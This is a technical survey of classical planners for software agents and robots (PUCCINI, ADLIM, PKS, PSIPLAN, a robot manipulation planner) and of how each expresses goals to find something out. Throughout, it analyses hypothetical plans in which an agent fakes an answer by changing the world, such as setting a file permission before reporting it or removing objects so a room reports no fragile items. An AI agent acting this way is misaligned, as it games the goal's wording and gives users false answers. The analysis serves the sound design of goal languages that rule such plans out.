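For an `initially` goal, the link has to end at the step that makes the observation. Golden allows the softbot to change a value once it has determined the initial value, and a link lasting to the end of the plan would forbid this. The planner has to place any step that changes the fluent after the observation, because an earlier change would disturb the value that the softbot has to observe.

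This matters when a user asks the softbot to find out whether report.txt is group-readable and to make sure it ends up group-readable. An ordinary causal link would start at `ls -l`, so the planner could protect the link by running `chmod g+r` first. The softbot would then report the permission it had just set.

A link that starts at A<sub>0</sub> forces the planner to put `chmod g+r` after `ls -l`, so the softbot can answer the question correctly and make the change. Similarly, a link from A<sub>0</sub> can prevent the softbot from moving aips.tex into /papers before finding out where the file was.

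Ordinarily, a step threatens a link if it makes the protected condition false. That test would miss `chmod g+r` if the condition were that report.txt is group-readable, since the command makes this condition true. To enforce `initially` and `hands-off` as Golden defines them, the planner has to treat any change in whether the condition is true as a threat. The outline leaves some details open. In his paper, Golden concentrates on how PUCCINI achieves goals and refers readers to his 1997 dissertation, *Planning and Knowledge Representation for Softbots*, for other parts of the algorithm.

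Another unresolved detail is when PUCCINI may execute a step. As outlined, the main loop can execute an action while other goals are still open. If it ran `chmod g+r` before considering the `initially` goal, the softbot could no longer observe the initial permission. The planner would not report success, but it also couldn't go back to the file's original state.

The same problem would be more serious with a hands-off goal and a command such as `rm`. If the planner deleted a file before adding the link that protects files, adding the link later would not recover the file. An implementation could prevent this by processing all hands-off goals before executing anything, which would take little work because each goal only adds a link. It could also wait to change a fluent until it had observed the initial value that the user asked for. The outline does not include either precaution.

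Golden and colleagues had noticed a general form of this difficulty in XII. When an agent has to act to learn, and some actions are irreversible, exploring one plan can make another impossible. They illustrate this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a man must open one of two doors without knowing which one hides the tiger. He wins if he opens the other door, but he can't learn what is behind a door without opening it.

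### Checking an assumption after acting

SADL's operators do not require the softbot to know beforehand that a command will have the desired effect, so PUCCINI needs a way to use effects whose conditions are still unknown. It can add a verification link, which records an assumption that a later observation must check.

For example, the command `compress /papers/*` compresses aips.tex only if the file is in /papers. The table compares several plans for compressing aips.tex, including some that begin when the planner does not know whether the file is there.

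| Steps | What happens to the requirement that aips.tex be in /papers? |
|---|---|
| list /papers, then compress | the softbot checks it before acting |
| move aips.tex into /papers, then compress | the softbot makes it true before acting |
| compress, then list /papers | the softbot checks it after acting |
| compress, then move aips.tex into /papers | the softbot makes it true too late |
| compress, move aips.tex into /papers, then list /papers | the later listing can't show whether it was true in time |

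The plan that compresses the files and then lists /papers uses a verification link. If the listing includes aips.tex, the softbot can conclude that the file was there when the compress command ran. If it doesn't, the assumption that it was there was false, and the softbot has to try something else.

Moving the file afterwards is no substitute, because its new location does not show where it was earlier. The last plan fails even though it ends with an observation, because the move changes the condition the softbot needs to check. Golden therefore requires PUCCINI to protect that condition between the original action and the observation.

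The planner implements verification links by relaxing an ordering rule. Normally, the step that supplies a condition must come before the step that needs it. The planner omits this requirement when the condition is a secondary precondition without an annotation and the effect that supports it is an observe effect. The final order of the steps then determines whether the observation checks the condition before or after the action. A cause effect must still come first, so the planner can't use a later `mv` to justify an earlier `compress`.

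An action can also verify its own assumption, in what Golden calls a self-link. If the softbot searches for aips.tex by running `ls /papers`, the command will report on the file only if it is in that directory, so the listing that gives the answer also confirms that the file is there.

The search for the user whose ID is "map" works the same way, and the output of `finger map` confirms whether the user exists. Without a self-link, the softbot could add an invented user with that ID to its model, but it would then wrongly treat the answer as already known.

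PUCCINI must not rely on effects that depend on an assumption until the softbot has checked that assumption. After `compress /papers/*`, for example, the planner does not yet record aips.tex as compressed, and it can't run a command whose primary precondition depends on aips.tex being compressed. The planner adds ordering constraints to make such a command wait for the listing. If the listing confirms the assumption, the planner can record the effect as true.

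Verification links remove one reason for unwanted changes, since PUCCINI does not have to move a file beforehand to guarantee that a command will work on it. But PUCCINI may still move the file to support an ordinary `satisfy` goal, so a user who wants the file to stay where it is needs a `hands-off` goal.

### PUCCINI's test on ten goals

Golden used his ten softbot goals mainly to test verification links, and ran three versions of PUCCINI on them. The full version could check an assumption before, during or after an action. The second, without flexible ordering, kept self-links but did not allow a later action to check an earlier one. The third had no verification links. For the comparison with XII, he left out three goals that required commands missing from XII's original operator set.

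The table gives the number of plans each planner considered. A dash means that the planner could not achieve the goal.

| Goal | PUCCINI, full version | PUCCINI, no flexible ordering | PUCCINI, no verification links | XII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 53 | – | – |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | – | – |
| 3 | 19 | 19 | – | 30 |
| 4 | 721 | – | – | 187 |
| 5 | 198 | 198 | 181 | not tested |
| 6 | 190 | 190 | – | not tested |
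| 7 | 565 | 565 | – | 3,619 |
| 8 | 70 | 70 | 70 | not tested |
| 9 | 321 | – | – | – |
| 10 | 797 | 797 | – | 792 |

The full version achieved all ten goals. The version without flexible ordering achieved eight, and the version without verification links achieved two. One of those two, goal 5, was to display every web page that both Dan Weld's and Oren Etzioni's home pages linked to. The full version used at most 20 seconds of computing time on any goal. Each goal took it between about one second and one minute, including the time to run the commands.

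Golden found little sign that verification links made the search larger by allowing more possible orders for the steps. The version without flexible ordering considered exactly as many plans as the full version for every goal it achieved. Disabling verification links altogether reduced the number of plans considered for goal 5 from 198 to 181 and did not change the number for goal 8.

The drop from ten goals to two exaggerates the value of verification links. Golden had written PUCCINI's operators for commands such as `ls` and `finger` with self-links in mind, and the operators were almost impossible to use without those links. He acknowledges that this makes the comparison somewhat unfair, and partly for that reason he tested XII, whose operators did not depend on verification links.

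XII achieved four of its seven goals. It could not express goals 1 and 2 without `initially`, and it failed on goal 9, which was to print a document in colour and report the status of the print job, because it lacked verification links. The `lpr` command sends a file to the printer but gives the softbot no information about the job, so the softbot has to run `lpq` afterwards to see whether the job exists and what its identifier is. According to Golden, this problem had stumped the softbot team from the beginning.

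Neither planner consistently considered fewer plans. XII considered fewer than PUCCINI for goal 4 but more than six times as many for goal 7. The planners also used different command descriptions, which makes their plan counts harder to compare.

These results don't show how often the annotations prevent a softbot from changing something it was only asked to find. Neither Golden's test nor the earlier test of XII compared a planner with and without the annotations, and no published study appears to have done so.

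A test of this kind could give PUCCINI the same file searches twice, first with `initially` goals and then with `satisfy` goals, and count how often the softbot renamed or moved a file to complete the search. The result would partly depend on the order in which the planner tried commands. For example, if it always tried `ls` before `mv`, it might make the core-dump mistake only when its searches failed to find the file.

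## How later planning languages express the goal of knowing something

Golden changed the notation for information goals again in 1999, a year after he described PUCCINI. His new language, ADLIM (Action Description Language for Information Manipulation), replaces goal annotations with goals that have one part about the start of the plan and one part about the end. Most other planning languages from the same period treat knowledge as part of the agent's state, and their planners test a goal only against the final state.

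The two designs differ when a user wants to know whether the file report.txt is group-readable. The softbot can either check its permissions with `ls -l` or make it group-readable with `chmod g+r`.

### ADLIM's goals about two moments

An ADLIM goal has the form A → B. As Golden defines it, if A is true before the plan runs, then B must be true after it has run. He compares A to an `initially` goal in SADL and B to a `satisfy` goal. With *s*<sub>0</sub> as the initial situation and *s*<sub>n</sub> as the final one, the goal has this meaning in the situation calculus:

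A(*s*<sub>0</sub>) ⇒ B(*s*<sub>n</sub>)

Golden's example is a killfile, a list of e-mail addresses from which the user wants no more mail. The user wants it to include everyone who has sent a message with "MAKE MONEY FAST" in the subject line. For every message `em`, the goal is:

`email-received(em) ∧ contains(subject(em), "MAKE MONEY FAST") → contains-line(sender(em), killfile)`

The left side is about the mail the user had received when giving the goal, so the softbot can't shorten its task by deleting messages. But Golden points out that the goal is still too weak, because a killfile that lists everyone who has ever written to the user also satisfies it. He therefore adds a strict version of the arrow, which requires B to hold at the end exactly when A held at the start:

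A(*s*<sub>0</sub>) ⇔ B(*s*<sub>n</sub>)

The report.txt example, worked through with Golden's definitions, shows that yes-or-no questions need the strict arrow too. Let P be the proposition that report.txt is group-readable. Suppose `ls -l` writes "yes" to a file named `answer` if P is true when the command runs, and "no" otherwise. Let Y be the proposition that `answer` contains "yes".

Golden checks a plan by goal regression, working backwards through the commands to find what must have been true at the start for Y to be true at the end. If the plan is only `ls -l`, Y is true at the end exactly when P was true at the start. The strict goal then becomes P ⇔ P, which holds whatever the permission was.

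If the plan is `chmod g+r` and then `ls -l`, Y is always true at the end. The strict goal becomes P ⇔ true, which the softbot can't establish without already knowing the answer. With the plain arrow, the goal becomes P ⇒ true, which always holds, so the plan satisfies it even though it reports "yes" no matter what the permission was.

The strict arrow also allows a plan in which the softbot toggles a setting and then works out its initial value from the new one, although SADL's rule for `initially` forbids such a plan.

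### Golden's criticism of `observe`

ADLIM also has no `observe` effects. In SADL, the effect of `ls /bin` is that the agent observes the name of every file in /bin. Golden objects that `ls` itself only prints text. A separate program, called a wrapper, interprets the text and updates the softbot's model, so the `observe` effect describes the command and the wrapper together.

The difference matters when a softbot sends the output of one command directly to another. The second command receives lines of text, not facts in the softbot's model, so a planner must represent what the lines contain. In ADLIM, `ls /bin` has a conditional effect. If a file is in /bin before the command runs, the output contains a line with the file's name.

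Golden calls the condition in this effect a contingent fact, because a file can be in /bin in one situation and not in another. The result is a simple observable, which a program can check from the text alone, as it can check that "foobar" contains "foo".

Effects and goals now have the same form. An effect relates the situations before and after one action, while a goal relates those before and after the whole plan. A planner can therefore work on a goal from either end. If the goal is A → C and the softbot has commands with the effects A → B and B → C, the planner can add either command to the plan first.

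The answer to an ADLIM question is a line in a file, so ADLIM's operators don't need a special kind of effect for learning. The goal refers to the initial situation, which is enough to distinguish learning a value from setting it.

### Knowing whether something is true at the end

Scherl and Levesque's *The Frame Problem and Knowledge Producing Actions* (1993) instead builds on Moore's possible worlds and represents knowledge in the situation calculus with a relation, K. K(*s*′, *s*) means that, as far as the agent knows in situation *s*, the actual situation might be *s*′. The agent knows *whether* P if it knows that P is true or knows that P is false.

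For report.txt, the softbot starts with two possible situations, one in which the group can read the file and one in which it can't. Suppose the group can't read it. Running `ls -l` rules out the first situation, because the output would have been different if the group could read the file. The softbot then knows that P is false, so it knows whether P is true.

`chmod g+r` makes P true in both situations without ruling out either. The softbot then knows that P is true, which is one way of knowing whether P is true, so setting a value always achieves a goal of this kind.

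The usual definition of a correct plan doesn't exclude this. *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?* (Levesque 1996) defines the planning task as finding a program that the robot would know at the outset leads to a final situation where the goal is satisfied. Both commands meet this standard if the goal is to know whether P.

The situation calculus can still express the question the user meant to ask, if a situation includes the history of actions that led to it. Two histories remain possible for the softbot after `chmod g+r`. P is true at the end of both but was true at the start of only one, so the softbot doesn't know whether P was true at the start. Running `ls -l` now doesn't help, because its output is the same in both histories.

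If the softbot runs `ls -l` first, only one history remains possible, and a later `chmod` doesn't make the other possible again. A goal of knowing at the end whether P was true at the start therefore means the same as SADL's `initially(P, tv)`, but the goal has to refer to the start explicitly.

### PKS and the file it could have moved

Tracking every possible situation soon becomes impractical in a file system. Petrick and Bacchus's *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing* describes PKS, a planner that instead keeps several databases of what the agent knows. One database, K<sub>f</sub>, contains facts that the agent knows. Another, K<sub>w</sub>, contains facts whose truth value the agent will know after running a sensing command. A third does the same for values such as a file's size, and a fourth records that exactly one of several alternatives is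 true.

Bacchus and Petrick (1998) had introduced the first three in *Modeling an Agent's Incomplete Knowledge During Planning and During Execution*. They wanted to separate what an agent can predict while planning from what it learns when it acts. For example, an agent that plans to list a directory can predict that it will know which files are there, but it can't predict which files it will find.

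The operators in PKS distinguish observing a fact from changing it, much as UWL's operators do. `ls -l` would add P to K<sub>w</sub>, and `chmod g+r` would add P to K<sub>f</sub>. But the planner ignores this distinction when it tests a goal. The query K<sub>w</sub>(P) succeeds if the agent knows that P is true, knows that it is false, or will know which it is, so either command achieves the goal.

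Petrick and Bacchus mention the problem in one of their examples. The agent starts in the root directory and knows that paper.tex is in either the kr directory or the planning directory. Its goal is to know that the file is in its current directory. PKS took 0.16 seconds to find a plan in which the agent lists the contents of kr and then goes to whichever directory contains the file.

If the agent had a command for moving files, it could also achieve the goal by moving paper.tex to its current directory. The planner didn't consider this because it had no such command. Annotating the two directories in UWL the way the `wc` operator does could have ruled out the move even with `mv` available.

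PKS has the same strength and weakness when the goal is to know whether a safe's combination is 31-24-15. Its dialling operator doesn't require the agent to know the combination. Two more rules let the agent conclude that the number was right if the safe opened and wrong if it didn't, so the planner can find out by dialling. But a K<sub>w</sub> goal, unlike `initially`, would also let the planner reset the lock to that number if it had a command to do that.

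Petrick and Bacchus add two preconditions about knowledge to the dialling operator to speed up the search. The agent cannot dial if it already knows whether the safe is open, or if it knows that the combination is wrong. With 100 possible combinations, these preconditions reduced the planning time from 863 seconds to 0.34 seconds. Unlike the preconditions Golden rejected, they still let the agent dial when it has something to learn.

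### PSIPLAN and the empty room

In PSIPLAN, the rule that setting a value counts as knowing it is even more explicit. Babaian's *Hypothetical Planning* describes a version of the language in which KW(p) means that the agent knows whether p is true. This version separates domain actions, which change the world, from sensing actions, which only return information. But by the definition of KW, both p and its negation entail KW(p). If the planner accepts any effect that entails a goal, `chmod g+r` achieves KW(P).

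In one of Babaian's examples, a robot has the goal of knowing, for every object, whether it is both in room R and fragile. The robot knows that the room contains nothing except possibly the objects A and B. PSIPLAN can infer that the robot is missing information only about those two objects, because all other objects are outside the room and so can't be both in it and fragile.

By the same reasoning, the robot can achieve the goal without finding out whether anything is fragile. If it carries A and B out of the room, it knows that the room contains no fragile objects, because no objects are left there. A user who asked which fragile things were in the room would get the answer "none", even if A was a glass vase. Babaian doesn't discuss this plan, but it follows from the rules of the language.

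Babaian discusses a robot whose goal is that a room contain no fragile objects. The robot can remove everything it finds there, or check which objects are fragile and remove only those. Both plans are reasonable because the user wants the room to change. If the user only wanted to know whether the room contained fragile objects, a KW goal would need a further restriction to exclude the first plan.

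PSIPLAN improves on the softbot planners mainly by representing gaps in the agent's information more precisely. XII's local closed world information could record that the agent knew about every fragile item in a box. Babaian and Schmolze's *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* considers an agent that puts a cup into the box without knowing whether the cup is fragile. XII's kind of record is then no longer true, so the agent has to discard it. PSIPLAN keeps the record and lists the cup as an exception. This helps the agent avoid unnecessary sensing but doesn't restrict how it may find out whether the cup is fragile.

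### Planners that try to avoid sensing

Some planners look first for plans with little sensing, which makes an unwanted change more likely. Babaian's planner PSIPOP-SE can support an ordinary goal by hypothesising that it is already true, and a sensing command then checks the hypothesis. For example, if it needs a source for a paper, it can hypothesise that a certain online collection has the paper and then query that collection. To limit the search, it first looks for plans with no hypotheses and then gradually allows more.

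In a file search, this order would make the core-dump mistake more likely. Suppose the goal is that some file have the name core-dump, and the planner has operators for `mv` and `ls`. The planner would try renaming paper.tex first, because that requires no hypothesis, whereas listing a directory requires the hypothesis that the file is there.

Babaian used PSIPOP-SE in Writer's Aid, a program that finds papers and bibliographic records for an author. The two sample actions in the paper, querying a bibliography and downloading a paper, can't lead to this mistake because neither can add a paper to a bibliography.

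*Heuristics for Planning in Domains with Unbounded, Incomplete Information* (Shaked and Weld, 2003) contains the mistake, even though Weld helped design UWL and SADL. The paper uses a simplified version of SADL in which the `ls` operator still has `observe` effects, but its example goal has no annotation. The agent is in the root directory and has to find a PDF file, defined as a file whose name ends in .pdf. Shaked and Weld note that after listing the directory, the agent might be able to run `mv(core, newfile.pdf)`, and they count this as achieving the goal.

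The command renames a file named core but doesn't turn it into a PDF. Shaked and Weld don't comment on this, since their subject is how to estimate which actions will lead to a goal quickly.

Their estimates can also lead the planner to create a file instead of finding one. In the next step of the example, the agent has found paper.tex and a subdirectory named papers. It can search the subdirectory, or it can run `latex` and then `dvipdf` to make a PDF from paper.tex. Shaked and Weld observe that the planner might choose the conversion because it is unlikely to need sensing. This would suit a user who wants a PDF of that paper, but not one looking for a PDF they saved last month. Shaked and Weld had not yet implemented the proposal, so there are no tests of how often a planner would make either choice.

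### What a knowledge goal must add

A goal of knowing whether P is true can exclude setting P if the goal includes some information about the past. PKS has no built-in goal of this kind, but there are two ways to construct one from its existing features.

One approach uses the difference between what the agent will know and what the planner can predict. PKS goals can include negated queries, so a user could ask for K<sub>w</sub>(P) and also require that the planner can predict neither that P will be true nor that it will be false. A plan that uses `chmod g+r` doesn't satisfy this goal, because the planner can predict the answer before it runs anything, but a plan that uses only `ls -l` does, because the planner can't predict the answer.

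This goal also rejects the plan that looks at the permission and then changes it, because the planner can predict the final value. The goal fails, too, if the agent already knows the answer when the user asks. It works only because PKS tests it during planning. Once the softbot has run `ls -l`, it knows the value of P, so the two extra conditions are no longer both true.

The second way is to add a new proposition, P<sub>0</sub>, meaning that the file was group-readable at the start. No command changes P<sub>0</sub>. The operator for `chmod` records that the permission has changed. Under an additional rule, if the agent knows whether P and knows that the plan has not yet changed the permission, it also knows whether P<sub>0</sub>. The user's goal is K<sub>w</sub>(P<sub>0</sub>).

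PKS permits rules of this form. One of its sample rules lets a robot conclude that an object was fragile if the robot dropped it and found it broken. The disadvantage is that the designer has to add a proposition for every fluent a user might ask about, and make every operator that changes such a fluent record the change.

The table shows, for each goal and each of the four plans for report.txt, whether the softbot can establish that the plan achieves the goal. The softbot doesn't know the permission at the start. In the ADLIM rows, `ls -l` writes its output to a file.

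| Goal | `ls -l` alone | `chmod g+r` alone | `ls -l`, then `chmod g+r` | `chmod g+r`, then `ls -l` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADLIM, plain arrow | yes | no | yes | yes |
| ADLIM, strict arrow | yes | no | yes | no |
| know whether P at the end (situation calculus, PKS, PSIPLAN) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| know at the end whether P was true at the start (situation calculus) | yes | no | yes | no |
| PKS, answer not predictable | yes | no | no | no |
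| PKS, with P<sub>0</sub> added | yes | no | yes | no |

Three of the rows match `initially`. The row for an unpredictable answer matches find-out with a ban on changing P throughout the plan.

PSIPLAN would also need an extra proposition. Babaian defines PSIPLAN's meaning with a structure from Son and Baral, which pairs the actual state of the world with the set of states the agent considers possible. Each state describes a single moment. If two possible states differ only in whether the group can read report.txt, they become the same state after `chmod g+r`, and the structure keeps no record that they differed.

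### Robots that identify objects by description

Robots face the core-dump problem when a person describes an object instead of naming it. Kaelbling, LaGrassa and Lozano-Pérez (2021), in *Specifying and achieving goals in open uncertain robot-manipulation domains*, describe a system in which a robot has to work out which object a description fits before it can do anything with that object. One of their goals is to have a heavy green can on a desk:

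`∃o. B(Den(λx. Can(x) ∧ Green(x) ∧ Heavy(x), o), 0.9) ∧ B(On(o, desk), 0.9)`

Here B(φ, 0.9) means that the robot believes φ with a probability of at least 0.9. The first part of the goal is that some object `o` fits the description, and the second is that the same object is on the desk. "Heavy" means 400 grams or more.

In the example, the robot already knows of a box and two cans, one green and one blue. It moves the box out of the way, picks up the green can and finds that it weighs only 100 grams. No other object it knows of is likely to fit, so it looks in a part of the room it has not explored. There it finds another green can, which weighs 500 grams, and puts it on the desk. Kaelbling and colleagues also tested the system on a real robot, which picked up two oil bottles to find the heavy one.

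The robot can identify an object either by examining one it knows about or by searching a region for a new one. Both methods gather information, but the goal doesn't prohibit changing an object to fit the description. To achieve the first part of the goal, the robot only has to believe that the object has the right properties, so if it had an operator for painting, it could paint the blue can green.

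The planner might even choose painting because of how it scores plans. Each step scores −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the step will have the desired result, and the planner looks for the lowest total. Suppose the robot needs a green can and estimates that a known can has a 10 per cent chance of being green. With natural logarithms, relying on that chance scores about 2.3, while painting the can with a 95 per cent chance of success scores about 0.05. The robots in the experiments could not paint, because they could only move, look, pick things up and put them down.

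Kaelbling and colleagues criticise an earlier planner for not accounting for actions that modify the objects a robot is sensing. Their own system updates the robot's beliefs after every action and makes a new plan if necessary. This keeps the beliefs accurate, but the belief that a can is green would be accurate whether the can was green all along or the robot had painted it.

Descriptions that mention an object's location cause problems even without a paint operator, because these robots move things. Suppose a person asks a robot to move the can on the side table to the desk. If both conditions apply to the final state, the can has to be on the side table and on the desk at once. SADL avoids this conflict with `initially`, as in the request to rename paper.tex to kr.tex. In the robot's language, the person would have to describe the can by a property that doesn't change when the robot moves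 it, such as its colour.
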